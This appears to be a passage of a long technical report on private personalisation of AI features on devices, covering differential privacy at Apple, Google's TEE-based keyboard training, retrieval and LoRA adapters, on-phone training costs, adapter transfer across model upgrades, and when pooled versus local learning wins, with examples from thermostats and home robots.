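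The same example shows why a budget is necessary. If a phone flipped new coins for the same question every day, it would report about 15 yeses over 20 days if the truth was yes and about 5 if it was no. The phone has to reuse its first answer or stop answering.

Adding noise on every phone makes the result much less accurate. If a trusted collector gathered the true answers and added noise only to the total, noise of about 1.3 people would be enough for the same ε. The company could then see that about 100 people used the phrase, but not who they were. Secure aggregation can recover much of this accuracy without a trusted collector, because each phone can add a small share of the noise and the server receives only the noisy total.

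### How Apple finds common prompts and typical emails

Apple adds noise on the device to the data it collects to improve Genmoji, a feature that draws an emoji from a description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes the method. Apple polls randomly chosen devices whose owners have opted in to sharing Device Analytics, and asks whether they have seen a particular fragment of a prompt. A device may send the true answer or a random one that names a different fragment or reports no match. Apple does not receive an IP address or any identifier that it could link to an Apple Account.

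Apple sets the noise so that a term becomes discoverable only when hundreds of people use it. The post does not give ε or the number of devices polled, so outsiders cannot check that threshold, but it is plausible. With 100,000 phones, the standard error in the coin-flip example would be about 270 people, so a phrase would need several hundred users to stand out.

Apple uses the popular prompts to test whether changes to its models improve responses to the kinds of requests people actually make. A prompt containing a friend's name should stay hidden, and so should a problem that affects only a few dozen people, even if they would like Apple to know about it.

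Polling for fragments does not work for whole emails, because hardly any two are alike. For features such as email summaries, Apple starts with synthetic messages:

1. A language model writes a large set of messages on many topics without seeing anyone's email. Apple's example is an invitation to play tennis at 11:30 the next morning.
2. Apple converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as its language, topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of participating devices.
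3. Each device computes embeddings for a few of its owner's recent emails and finds the synthetic message closest to them.
4. The device reports its choice with noise, and Apple learns which synthetic messages devices choose most often.
5. Apple uses the winners to produce training or test data. It can also write variations, such as replacing tennis with soccer, and run another round.

A model trained on real records can reproduce near-copies of them, so Ponomareva and colleagues call it a common and dangerous misconception that synthetic data is automatically private. In Apple's design, the model that writes the synthetic messages has no access to users' emails, which affect only the noisy choices among those messages.

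Differential privacy also allows outputs that closely resemble a rare text, even though it limits how much one person's data can change the probability of an output. Bao and colleagues designed their system to avoid, with high probability, outputs close to any text that has too few similar texts around it. Apple's practice of keeping only the most popular synthetic messages probably has a similar effect, although Apple does not describe it as a guarantee.

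Apple has not published how much this method improves its email features. The closest evidence comes from Hou and colleagues, who tested a related method on public text divided among simulated devices. The devices scored a language model's synthetic texts for similarity to their own text, and the researchers fine-tuned the model to write more like the higher-scoring ones. On abstracts of biology papers, with an ε of 1, this closed 68% of the gap in next-word accuracy between fully private and non-private training, compared with 52% for earlier synthetic-data methods and 10% for federated learning with differential privacy. The server can also use a language model too large for any phone, because the phones only score its output. But biology abstracts are much tidier than people's emails, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

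### Apple's rule on training data and its new exception

Apple long combined these methods with a rule about its foundation models, the large general models on which it builds its AI features. In a legal summary dated 1 January, Apple (2026) stated that it "does not use our users' private personal data or user interactions" to train them. Apple repeated the rule in June, when it announced the third generation of these models.

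That rule now has an exception. On 14 September 2026, Apple released iOS 27 and a new version of its assistant, Siri AI. During setup, Apple asks users to let it collect their text and audio from Siri, Dictation and Translate to help improve its foundation models. Users can choose "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now", according to *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026). The German site MacTechNews reported in *Siri AI und KI-Training* (2026) that Apple had edited its rule after the end of August to add an exception for people who explicitly choose to help improve the models.

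Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Neely of AppleInsider, who called the change a reversal, and Miller, who stressed that Apple was collecting the same types of data as before. Both are right, because Apple already collected Siri recordings from people who agreed, to improve Siri and Dictation, but may now train its foundation models on them too. Users still have to opt in, whereas with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic they have to opt out. However, the consent screen favours agreement. As MacTechNews pointed out, the button for sharing is a prominent blue and the one for declining is grey, and "Not Now" suggests that Apple will ask again.

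Under Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, the company may store the audio and transcripts of all of a participant's Siri and Dictation requests for up to two years, and longer for the few that people review. This data does not go through the noisy polling used for Genmoji. Apple labels it with a random identifier that changes several times an hour and is not linked to the person's account. But a request's content can identify someone, and reviewers may also see details such as the names of the person's contacts. The choice made on an iPhone about whether to participate also applies to new Apple devices and supported HomeKit accessories that use Siri and are set up with that iPhone.

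Those terms still use the setting's older name and do not mention foundation models, so it is unclear whether they cover everything Apple collects through the new screen. Apple learns what is common across many devices through Device Analytics, while the Siri setting gives it what individual people said. It may want both kinds of data because a count of popular phrases does not include the sound of a misheard request.

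### How Google trains its keyboard in protected hardware

Google has taken another approach with Gboard, its Android keyboard. The system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026 relies on trusted execution environments, or TEEs. A TEE is a protected part of a processor that hides data from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running. Several companies already use TEEs or similar protections to answer requests that are too demanding for a phone. Google now uses them for training as well:

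1. A phone selects the examples needed for a training task. It checks that a public log lists the software of Google's key service, which itself runs in TEEs, and an access policy. The policy contains the training program and digital fingerprints of the software that may run it.
2. The phone encrypts the examples, ties them to that policy and uploads them. Google's staff can store the files but cannot decrypt them.
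3. When Google starts training, the key service gives the decryption keys only to TEEs running the software named in the policy. One TEE runs the program and passes work to others after checking their software too.
4. The program trains the model and adds noise. Only results that the program releases, such as noisy versions of the model, leave the TEEs in readable form.

The keys also expire. With a 30-day limit, if Google spends six days collecting data, the training program has 24 days to produce its results.

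Restarting a program after a crash could weaken users' privacy if it released the same models again with new noise. Suppose a program releases a noisy model every 10 rounds and fails during round 206. If Google could restart it from round 150, it would get second versions of several models and could compare the two versions of each to learn more about the users. The system therefore allows a restart only from the progress saved at the end of rounds 200 to 205.

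This design changes what "federated" means, because the phone uploads encrypted raw data and Google's server does the training, whereas in classic federated learning the phone does the training and its raw data never leaves it. In 2024, Google's researchers had already redefined federated learning by people's control over their data and the programs that may use it, rather than by where the computation happens. They had also used the same upload and key system to produce private statistics on how people use AI features.

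### What the new keyboard system gained

The first improvement was that more people contributed. During the 38 days the old system spent training a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were at some point charging, on Wi-Fi and available, but only 8.5 million of them contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The old system was also more likely to select phones that were available often or when few others were, so their owners had more influence on the model.

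The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Preparing an upload is much less work for a phone than training a model, so interruptions rarely mattered. Most of the available phones that did not upload had no suitable data.

Collecting all the uploads first also reduces the noise required, because the program can space out its use of each phone's data. For an English model, Google collected 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 in each round. Using them all takes about 1,800 rounds, so no phone's data appears more than three times in 5,000 rounds. In the old system, one phone could contribute up to eight times, with as few as 561 rounds between contributions. The old system would have needed nearly twice as much noise to meet the same privacy budget.

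Google then tested English models on real users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The table shows the main results, along with the earlier figures for the Japanese model.

| Measure | Model | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions used | Japanese | 8.5 million devices | 17.8 million uploads |
| Training time | English | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Privacy budget (zCDP) | English | 0.641 | 0.215 |
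| Approximate ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ (calculated here) | English | 8.3 | 4.7 |

The old model's budget of 0.641 is adjusted so that both figures assume the same way of adding noise. Typing speed and how often people modified the keyboard's suggestions did not change meaningfully. The new system gave people stronger privacy without making the keyboard worse, but the test did not show that it improved the keyboard. Google could have kept the old budget and used less noise, which might have improved the suggestions.

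Google reports its budgets in zCDP, a form of differential privacy whose measure of loss, ρ, is easy to add up over thousands of rounds. The ε figures in the table are not Google's. They come from the standard conversion:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

Cutting the zCDP budget to a third therefore cuts ε by less than half. An ε of 4.7 still allows one person's data to make a result more than 100 times as likely, compared with about 4,000 times for an ε of 8.3 and three times in the coin-flip example. These are worst-case limits, and an attacker who does not already know almost everything about the other users would probably learn far less. But on the mathematics alone, the new guarantee improves on a loose one and is still not strict.

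### Where the protection could fail

The old system sent Google's servers changes to the model, hidden by secure aggregation and noise, while the new one sends them what people typed, encrypted. Google's staff see less than before if the encryption and the TEEs work, but if these fail, an attacker could read what people typed, which is worse than obtaining the sum of thousands of changes.

TEEs have known weaknesses. An attacker can sometimes work out what a program is doing from side channels, such as its timing or its pattern of memory use, without reading the protected data directly. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has such limitations. They also note that Google can see which encrypted uploads go into each round, though not what they contain. Hiding which uploads are used would let them prove a stronger privacy guarantee with the same amount of noise.

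A phone can confirm that the training program appears in the public log, but outside experts have to read the code to judge whether it adds enough noise. Google can also supply settings and some private data-processing code while the program is running, and these do not appear in the log. Auditors can inspect how the published program uses them and check whether the privacy guarantee would hold whatever Google supplies. This is still a clear improvement on the old system, in which device owners could, with considerable effort, inspect the software on their phones but could not check what ran on the server.

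Google has also used the system only for small models, with up to 10 million parameters. The smaller of Apple's two on-device foundation models has 3 billion, 300 times as many. The experiments used as few as 14 machines. Google expects that much larger models may need TEEs with graphics processors, as well as faster communication between the machines.

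## How a device learns one household

A personal instance can correct compromises such as Ben's keyboard suggesting "tomorrow" when he prefers "later". The software can store Ben's choices as settings, look up things he has written before, or train extra weights on his history. The more a method changes the model itself, the harder it is for Ben to see what the device has learned about him.

### Settings, vocabularies and maps

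The simplest kind of personalisation is a file that ordinary software reads. A thermostat has a schedule, a smart speaker has a list of lamp names, and a robot vacuum has a floor plan marked with the rooms its owner has closed off. Drawing the floor plan is complicated because the robot has to work out where the walls are and where it is at the same time. But drawing it does not change the weights of the robot's models, and the owner can view, correct and delete the finished map.

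Software can also suggest settings based on past use. *YAZSES* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a dictation program for computers that does this without sending anything off the machine. Its speech recogniser accepts a short text along with the audio, and words in that text become more likely to appear in the transcript. A user can therefore add a colleague's name, like Siobhan, to a personal vocabulary. If the user opts in, the program also keeps an encrypted record of transcripts and corrections and searches it for useful changes to propose, such as a new vocabulary word, a different loudness threshold or a larger speech model.

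The program tests each proposal on a later part of the record that it did not use to make the proposal, and the user decides whether to accept it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet measured how much this improves accuracy. The approach is also limited to the settings the program's designer thought to provide, and none of them covers the way Ben declines an invitation.

### Stored memories

Retrieval can use anything the device has recorded. In the formula y = f(x, w), it changes the input x and leaves the weights w alone:

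y = f(x + R(x, P, k), w)

Here P is the store of the user's records, R is a search program that returns the k records most relevant to x, and the plus sign means that the software combines the records and the request into one input. If Ben starts replying to "Are you coming on Friday?", the program might find four earlier replies to invitations and place them before the new message for the model to imitate. A common search method, BM25, scores a record by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight. Other methods compare embeddings, so they can match "dinner" with "supper".

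*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues) introduced the benchmark that much of the research in this area uses. It has seven tasks, each pairing a question with one person's past answers to similar questions. The model must choose one of 15 tags for a film, predict a star rating from the text of a review, decide which of two papers a researcher cited, or write a headline, paper title, email subject or tweet as that person would. The film tags come from MovieLens, the reviews from Amazon and the headlines from the Huffington Post.

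Their results on email subjects show how much the search matters. They scored each generated subject from 0 to 1 by how much its wording overlapped with the user's. A small model trained for the task scored 0.379 without personal records, 0.486 with one of the user's emails picked at random, and 0.586 with one picked by BM25.

In *HUOZIIME*, Shan, Xu and Che (2026) built a Chinese keyboard for Android that does all of this on the phone. Its language model has 0.6 billion parameters and takes up 485 megabytes after compression. Searching the memory at every keystroke would be too slow, so they trained the model to output a special marker when it needs a fact. The marker starts a search, and the model uses the results to complete the sentence. After a conversation ends, the same model extracts facts worth keeping and writes them to a plain-text store that the owner can read.

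In tests on invented conversations, the search put the right memory among its top four results in 179 of 200 cases, and the model used it properly in 156 of those, so the two steps together worked 78% of the time. The model did worse at deciding what to forget, failing to reject 35 of the 122 passages it should have ignored. A memory that fills up with irrelevant or sensitive fragments becomes less useful and more of a privacy risk. Only four people tried the keyboard, all volunteers from the team, so their favourable opinions are weak evidence.

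A stored memory takes effect at once, and deleting the record removes it from future answers. However, using stored memories makes the input for every request longer, which takes time and power on a phone. Retrieval also helps only when a relevant record exists.

### Adapters

Training on the user's history can capture habits that no single record contains. In the robot experiments, training a small add-on model on one robot was much safer than retraining the whole policy. Adapters apply the same idea to language models.

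The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A language model stores its weights in large tables called matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W becomes W + BA

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 2,048 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 2,048 columns. Their product is as large as W, but training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in B and A, or 1.6% as many. This makes the adapter less flexible than retraining all of W, because a rank of 16 lets it change what the matrix does in only 16 independent directions.

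The complete adapter in *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) has 17.4 million parameters, on a base model with 1.7 billion, and takes up 35 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. A phone has to store adapters only for the people who use it, so the saving matters even more to a company that stores personal instances on its servers. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, calculated that full copies of an 11-billion-parameter model for a million users would need 45,000 terabytes, whereas adapters would need 55. Even 55 terabytes is a burden, and *PLUME* (2026) reports that cutting the rank to save space makes personal adapters noticeably worse.

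### Learning the task first and the person second

A history of a few hundred film tags is too small to teach a model both what film tagging involves and how one person does it. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, split the job into two stages:

1. A server trains a task adapter on records from many people and adds it permanently to the base model's weights.
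2. A second training run, which can happen on the user's device, freezes the result and trains a personal adapter on that user's records alone.

The final weights are W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, where B₁A₁ is learned from many people's data and B₂A₂ from one person's. So even this form of private personalisation usually begins with a shared model, whose training data can be public, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, or come from other customers.

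A large part of the improvement comes from the shared stage. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) measured this on LaMP with people whose records were not in the task adapter's training data. In that study, retrieval means adding four of the person's own records to the input.

| Task | Base model | With retrieval | With task adapter | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
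| Film tags (accuracy) | 13.6% | 27.8% | 46.8% | 54.7% |
| Star ratings (accuracy) | 43.7% | 64.8% | 71.2% | 78.4% |
| Citations (accuracy) | 50.0% | 54.9% | 53.6% | 71.6% |
| Headlines (word overlap, 0 to 1) | 0.136 | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.211 |

A model trained to tag films, with no information about the user, did far better than one that had the user's records but no training on the task. Citations are the exception, because the only clue to which paper someone cited is that person's earlier writing. The next section covers how much a device can learn about one home from other people's data.

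Tan and colleagues also showed that a personal adapter can add to retrieval. For each question, they kept only the 100 records in the user's history that were least similar to it. When generating paper titles, retrieval's score fell from 0.505 to 0.475, the same as using no personal data. The personal adapter's score fell from 0.519 to 0.493 but stayed above that level, apparently because the adapter had learned something general about how the person writes titles.

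### Training on an iPhone

Geyko and colleagues ran the second stage on an iPhone 17 Pro. They trained personal adapters for a 3-billion-parameter language model, using the product reviews of five LaMP users. They describe their measurements as the first of complete training runs for a multi-billion-parameter language model on a phone.

The first obstacle was memory, because training needs more of it than inference. The program must keep intermediate results from every layer and three extra numbers for every weight it trains. The phone has 12 gigabytes, but iOS shuts down any app that uses more than about 6. Three techniques kept the peak to 4.1 gigabytes. The adapter limited training to a fraction of a percent of the model's weights, the program stored the frozen weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, and it discarded most intermediate results and recalculated them when needed. An 8-billion-parameter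 model ran out of memory on almost all the reviews.

The cost of a run depends on the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. One user had 405 reviews. Each training example also included up to four earlier reviews, to match the way the finished model would receive its input, which brought the typical length to about 530 tokens. The program went through the history three times:

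- 405 records × 3 passes × 530 tokens ≈ 640,000 tokens
- 640,000 tokens × 0.01 seconds = 6,400 seconds, or 1 hour 47 minutes
- 640,000 tokens × 0.04 joules = 25,600 joules, or 46% of a 55,600-joule battery

The actual run took 1 hour 44 minutes on battery power and used 47% of a charge. For a user with 987 reviews, the fully charged phone ran out of battery a little over halfway through. When the phone was plugged in, that run took more than seven hours.

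Heat roughly doubled the processing time. A cool phone processed 166 tokens a second, but iOS slowed the processor as it warmed up, and within about half an hour the rate had settled between 83 and 89. Resting for three seconds after every step to let the phone cool made each step faster, but the phone completed about a fifth fewer steps per hour.

A more awkward restriction is that iOS cuts off an app's access to this phone's graphics processor within seconds of the app leaving the foreground. The owner would have to keep the training app open, with the screen on, for the whole run. Android lets apps do more in the background. Phones already put off jobs such as photo indexing until they are charging, and Geyko and colleagues want operating systems to treat training the same way.

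A bug accounted for some of the training time and energy. Training works backwards through the frozen model to calculate how the adapter should change. MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, contained a fast routine for that step, but the routine had errors and the library never called it. Repairing it cut the 405-review run from 2 hours 33 minutes to 1 hour 44 minutes and reduced energy use by a third. Of ten other libraries the researchers checked, only one had an equivalent routine. Developers have spent years tuning phone software to run models but have done very little to tune it for training them, so training time and energy use may well fall further.

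Leaving the early layers without adapters speeds up training because the backward calculation can stop sooner. Adapting only the last 24 of the model's 36 layers raised the speed by 34% to 45% and lowered film-tagging accuracy by about one percentage point. Making the adapter smaller would save less, because the frozen model accounts for more than nine-tenths of the work.

### How much a personal adapter improves the answers

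Geyko and colleagues trained film-tagging adapters for 100 LaMP users, once on the phone and once on a server, to compare their quality. The model received one retrieved record with each question, both with and without the adapter, so the test measured what the adapter added to a little retrieval. The adapters raised accuracy from 36.6% to 48.6% on the phone and from 36.1% to 48.8% on the server, so those trained on the phone were almost as accurate. Most of the users' histories were short, and the typical adapter took only three minutes to train.

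An adapter trained on somebody else's film tags added only 1.2 points, so most of the improvement came from learning about the individual. But the gains varied widely between users. The 12-point gain counts every question equally, which gives heavy users more influence. When every user is counted equally, the average gain on the phone was 2.7 points. Users with fewer than 100 records gained between 0 and 4 points on average, while the eight with 100 or more gained 17.

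Chen and colleagues noticed that many entries in LaMP's film-tagging data have overlapping histories and probably belong to the same person. After merging these entries, they counted 50 people, one of whom accounted for 56% of the test questions. Geyko and colleagues, following Tan and colleagues, treated every entry as a separate user, so their 100 users are probably far fewer than 100 people.

On the other tasks, the personal adapters made little difference. Accuracy on news categories rose from 80.5% to 81.1%, headlines hardly changed, and paper titles and tweets became slightly worse. For star ratings, the task that used up half a battery, the average error fell from 0.223 to 0.205 stars, but that test had only about one question per user. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence on ratings, from 100 people with 450 training reviews each. Personal adapters reached 75.1% accuracy, against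 64.0% for a task adapter alone. But their task adapter was hardly better than none, so part of that gain may have come from learning how ratings work in general.

Salemi and Zamani's results were much less favourable to adapters. Across the seven LaMP tasks, retrieval improved an 11-billion-parameter model's scores by 14.92% on average, personal adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. Chen and colleagues, however, found that adapters worked better than retrieval for film tags. Three models were between 6 and 17 points more accurate with personal adapters than with the eight most similar tagged films from the same histories added to the input.

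Two differences in method probably explain most of this. Salemi and Zamani kept other users' data out of the model, so their adapters had to learn both the task and the person. They also tested ordinary LaMP users, whereas Chen and colleagues chose people with at least 92 tagged films. Salemi and Zamani found that adapters worked better for people with more data. A new device should therefore start with retrieval, which can help from the first few records. An adapter becomes worth training after about a hundred examples of the same kind of decision, and it works best with retrieval still on.

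### When the vendor replaces the base model

A personal adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, and vendors replace their base models often. Chen and colleagues counted at least three changes to the model on Apple's devices in roughly the year up to June 2026. Apple used to let developers train adapters that taught the model skills their apps needed, but they had to retrain them for each new version. Apple told a developer in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* that it no longer supports adapters as of OS 27, the 2026 generation of its operating systems. Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) describes built-in semantic search for apps, which is the main component of retrieval. Geyko and colleagues note that the language models built into phones have the same weights for every user, so personal adapters are still mostly a research technique.

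Chen and colleagues studied how a model upgrade would affect owners who did have an adapter. Their largest group of tests used film tags from 19 people and three upgrades between openly available models. In two of the upgrades, the new model had fewer layers and a 63% larger vocabulary of tokens. Three-quarters of its attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another, also used a different design. Many of the matrices that the old adapter modified did not exist in the new model.

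Falling back on the task adapter that the vendor ships with the new model made film tagging 12 to 15 points less accurate than before the upgrade. Copying the old adapter across is possible if the vendor has retrained the model without changing its structure, but in one such test accuracy still fell by 7.2 points because the adapter's corrections no longer suited the retrained weights.

Heirloom, the system Chen and colleagues built, uses the old personal model as a teacher. It works in two phases, so that only one base model has to fit in memory at a time:

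1. The phone runs the old model on film descriptions the owner has tagged before, without the tags, and records the probability it gives to each of the 15 possible tags. For 128 films, the record takes up less than 4 kilobytes.
2. The phone unloads the old model, loads the new one with the vendor's adapter, and trains that adapter until its probabilities match the recorded ones.

The training program measures the mismatch for each film with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

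mismatch = sum over all tags of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the old model's probability for a tag and q is the new model's. Suppose the old model gives a film 60% for "dark comedy", 30% for "violence" and 10% for "comedy", while the new one gives 40%, 40% and 20%. The mismatch is about 0.09, and it reaches zero when the probabilities agree. Matching all the probabilities preserves the owner's borderline preferences and was 2 to 3 points more accurate than copying only the old model's most probable tag.

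| Film-tagging accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old personal model | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New model, vendor's adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Heirloom, owner's film descriptions | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |
| Heirloom, public film descriptions | 53.8% | 58.0% | 55.1% |
| Retraining on the owner's saved tags | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |

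Heirloom kept the old model's accuracy in all three upgrades. In the first upgrade, the new model got wrong 14% of the questions that the old one had answered correctly, compared with 21% for retraining. But with Heirloom, the new model also learns the old one's mistakes. Retraining on the owner's real choices can correct them, and it did better than Heirloom on ratings and clearly better on headlines.

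For the middle upgrade, the transfer took 38 minutes on a OnePlus 15, an Android phone, and used 20% of the battery. An external fan cooled the phone during the timed runs. Retraining took about 10 minutes and 5% of the battery, because it needed fewer passes through the data. If the phone has kept the owner's tags, retraining is therefore the better choice. The reason to use Heirloom is the privacy benefit of deleting those tags.

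That benefit is smaller than it looks. Heirloom works well partly because the old model, shown a film it trained on, usually gives the tag the owner chose. Anyone who obtained the adapter, the base model and the list of films could recover many of the deleted tags by showing the model those films. A later section covers what training leaves in a model's weights.

Chen and colleagues tested only single upgrades. If a phone's base model changed three times in a year, the phone would have to train each new copy from the previous one, and small errors could build up.

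### From film tags to a household

LaMP suits the study of personal adapters because it has many people, long histories and a known right answer to every question. Devices in homes seldom have such answers to learn from. If Ben turns off a lamp that the system switched on, he may have disliked the light or left the room. Each LaMP history is also meant to belong to one person, whereas a kitchen speaker picks up the voices of everyone who lives there and their guests.

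The experiments tested one task at a time. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that real users want help with many kinds of task and that their interests change. Chen and colleagues could not study changing interests, because the film data has no usable dates and they had to shuffle each person's history. Nobody has shown that a single personal adapter can learn a family's shopping habits, writing styles and bedtime routines together, or adapt when a baby arrives.

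Some of the measured gains may also be too small to notice. For headlines, the old personal models scored about 13 out of 100 for overlap with what the journalist wrote, only 1.3 to 1.6 points above a new model with no personal data, and nobody asked the journalists whether they could tell the difference.

Writing email subject lines is the LaMP task closest to everyday phone use, and the emails come from a private collection that the base model is unlikely to have seen in its original training. In Salemi and Zamani's tests, retrieval raised the score on this task from 0.335 to 0.433, while the best personal adapter reached 0.343.

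The film-tagging results should apply best to tasks where one person makes the same kind of choice hundreds of times from a short list, such as sorting notifications by urgency. None of the tasks tested involves sound, pictures or movement, so the results provide very little evidence about whether a home robot could learn where a family keeps its cups. A wrong film tag is also harmless, unlike a wrong guess about who may unlock the front door.

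## What carries over from one home to another

A new device has no record of its owners, so at first it must rely on what its maker learned from other people. How soon the household's own data becomes the better guide depends on how much households differ and how misleading each observation is. A thermostat is a convenient example because it has only one number to learn.

### The average home or this one

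Suppose every household has an ideal temperature, and these ideals vary between households with a variance of T (the average squared distance from the overall mean). The thermostat registers only dial adjustments, which people sometimes make because they have a cold or have just come in from the rain, so each adjustment equals the household's ideal plus noise with a variance of S. If T is 1 and S is 9, a household's ideal is typically about 1°C from the overall mean, while a single adjustment is typically about 3°C from the household's ideal.

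A thermostat that averages n adjustments from its own home has an expected squared error of S/n. If it uses the average of very many homes instead, its error is T, because the noise cancels out but the differences between households remain. Local learning is therefore more accurate once n exceeds S/T, which here means more than nine adjustments.

The thermostat can also combine the two averages, giving a weight of w to its own home and 1 − w to the others:

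error of the blend = w² × S/n + (1 − w)² × T

The error is lowest where its slope is zero, so 2w × S/n = 2(1 − w) × T. Solving for w gives

w = T / (T + S/n)

The table applies this to a household whose adjustments average 22°C, in a fleet that averages 20°C.

| Adjustments (n) | Local error | Pooled error | Weight on local data | Blend's error | Blend's setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 20.2°C |
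| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 21.0°C |
| 90 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 21.8°C |

The blend helps most when the two sources are equally good, and even then it only halves the error. With one adjustment or with 90, it barely improves on the better source alone.

A vendor can estimate both variances from its fleet. The spread of adjustments within each home gives S. If each household's average comes from nine adjustments, those averages have a variance of T + S/9, which is 2 in this example. Subtracting S/9 gives T.

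The errors in the table are averages over all households, and an unusual household can do much worse. If a family's ideal is 3°C from the mean, the pooled setting has a squared error of 9 for them. After nine adjustments, the blend's error is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5, while local learning's would be 1. If ideals follow a bell curve, about one household in 12 is far enough from the mean to be better off with local learning alone after nine adjustments. These households are hard to identify because the thermostat has only those nine noisy adjustments from each.

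### When pooling is worth it

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, worked out these errors exactly for estimating averages and, with similar results, for linear regression. If M participants each have n observations, the error of their pooled average is

S/(Mn) + T × (M − 1)/M

Pooling beats learning alone when each participant has fewer than S/T observations, however many participants there are. Each extra participant reduces the pooled error below that threshold and increases it above. In one of their examples, S is 10 and T is 1, so the threshold is 10 observations. Three participants with five observations each have an error of 2 alone and 1.3 together. With 25 observations each, the error is 0.4 alone and 0.8 together.

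Once participants can blend the pooled model with their own, some sharing always helps, however much data they have. But they may disagree about whom to share with. Suppose three participants have 30 observations each and a fourth has 300. The three smaller participants have an error of 0.333 alone, 0.278 if they pool with one another, and 0.280 if the fourth joins them. The fourth supplies 77% of the observations, so the pooled model mostly reflects that participant's data. If each participant can choose a separate weight for each of the others, the smaller participants' error falls to 0.269 and all four do best by staying together. A vendor that weights customers by how much data they produce could likewise end up with a model that mostly reflects its heaviest users.

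Donahue and Kleinberg assume that participants' true values are independent draws from one population, and that no participant knows how unusual their own value is. They also assume that participants cannot share raw data, so they combine only the models they have learned.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proved a related result for a wider class of models in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*. They use R² to measure how much devices differ, where R² is the average squared distance between each device's best weights and the mean of those weights. With m devices and N records in total, the error of federated averaging is at most proportional to 1/N + R², and the error of purely local training is at most proportional to m/N. If every device has n records, m/N equals 1/n, so the comparison closely resembles the one between T and S/n.

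They prove that, however much the devices differ, one of these two methods has a worst-case error within a constant factor of the best any algorithm can achieve. A developer could therefore train both, test them on records kept out of training, and use the better one. But in the thermostat example, choosing the better source instead of the blend can double the error, and the theorem still treats the two choices as equally good because it ignores constant factors. The researchers warn against concluding that the two simple methods are enough in practice.

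They also analysed a compromise called FedProx. Each device trains its own weights but pays a penalty for moving away from the shared ones:

penalty = (λ/2) × (distance from the shared weights)²

Setting λ to zero gives purely local training, while a very large λ forces every device to use the shared model. Chen, Zheng and colleagues suspect that FedProx is also optimal but could prove only a weaker guarantee. Their proofs assume that devices have similar amounts of data and that the error function is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. Neural networks do not meet the second condition, so experiments are needed to find out whether the same trade-off holds for robots and speech recognisers.

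### Robots in kitchens they have never entered

In 2023, a home robot still needed training in each new home. *On Bringing Robots Home* (Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of the Dobb-E system in 10 homes around New York. The system started from a model trained on 13 hours of recordings from 22 other homes. For each new task, a person gave five minutes of demonstrations and the model trained for another 15 minutes. The robot succeeded 81% of the time on 109 simple tasks. A year later, *Robot Utility Models* (2024) described models for five skills, including opening drawers and picking up napkins, that worked in new places without further training.

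In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose models for robots, compared shared and local data directly. Their wheeled, two-armed robots put dishes in the sink, packed things into a drawer, put away laundry and made a bed. The researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms absent from their training data. Each version trained on the same number of examples, so the comparison measured the effect of the variety of places rather than the amount of data.

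Performance generally improved with more training locations. The version trained on data from 104 locations did about as well as a control version trained on data from the test rooms. Both had first trained on movements from other kinds of robots, and both did far worse without that broader training.

T should count only the differences between homes that the model's input does not reveal. Homes look very different, but a robot with cameras can see where the sink is, so the differences that count are small for a plate in plain view. The result would probably not extend to finding the cupboard where a family keeps its baking trays, because the cameras cannot see through the door.

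*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested a later Physical Intelligence model in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. The model followed sequences of three to six instructions much more reliably than π0.5. It also folded shirts with a type of robot arm for which the researchers had collected no laundry data, succeeding 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who were also folding shirts with that robot for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

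π0.7 also addresses a problem with pooling. If some operators fold a shirt slowly and neatly and others fold it fast and badly, a model that imitates all of them may learn a poor mixture. Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and gave the model these labels along with the pictures. In use, the software asks for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. Removing the labels made the model worse on all the tasks in that comparison. In effect, the labels turn a hidden difference between recordings into one that the model can see.

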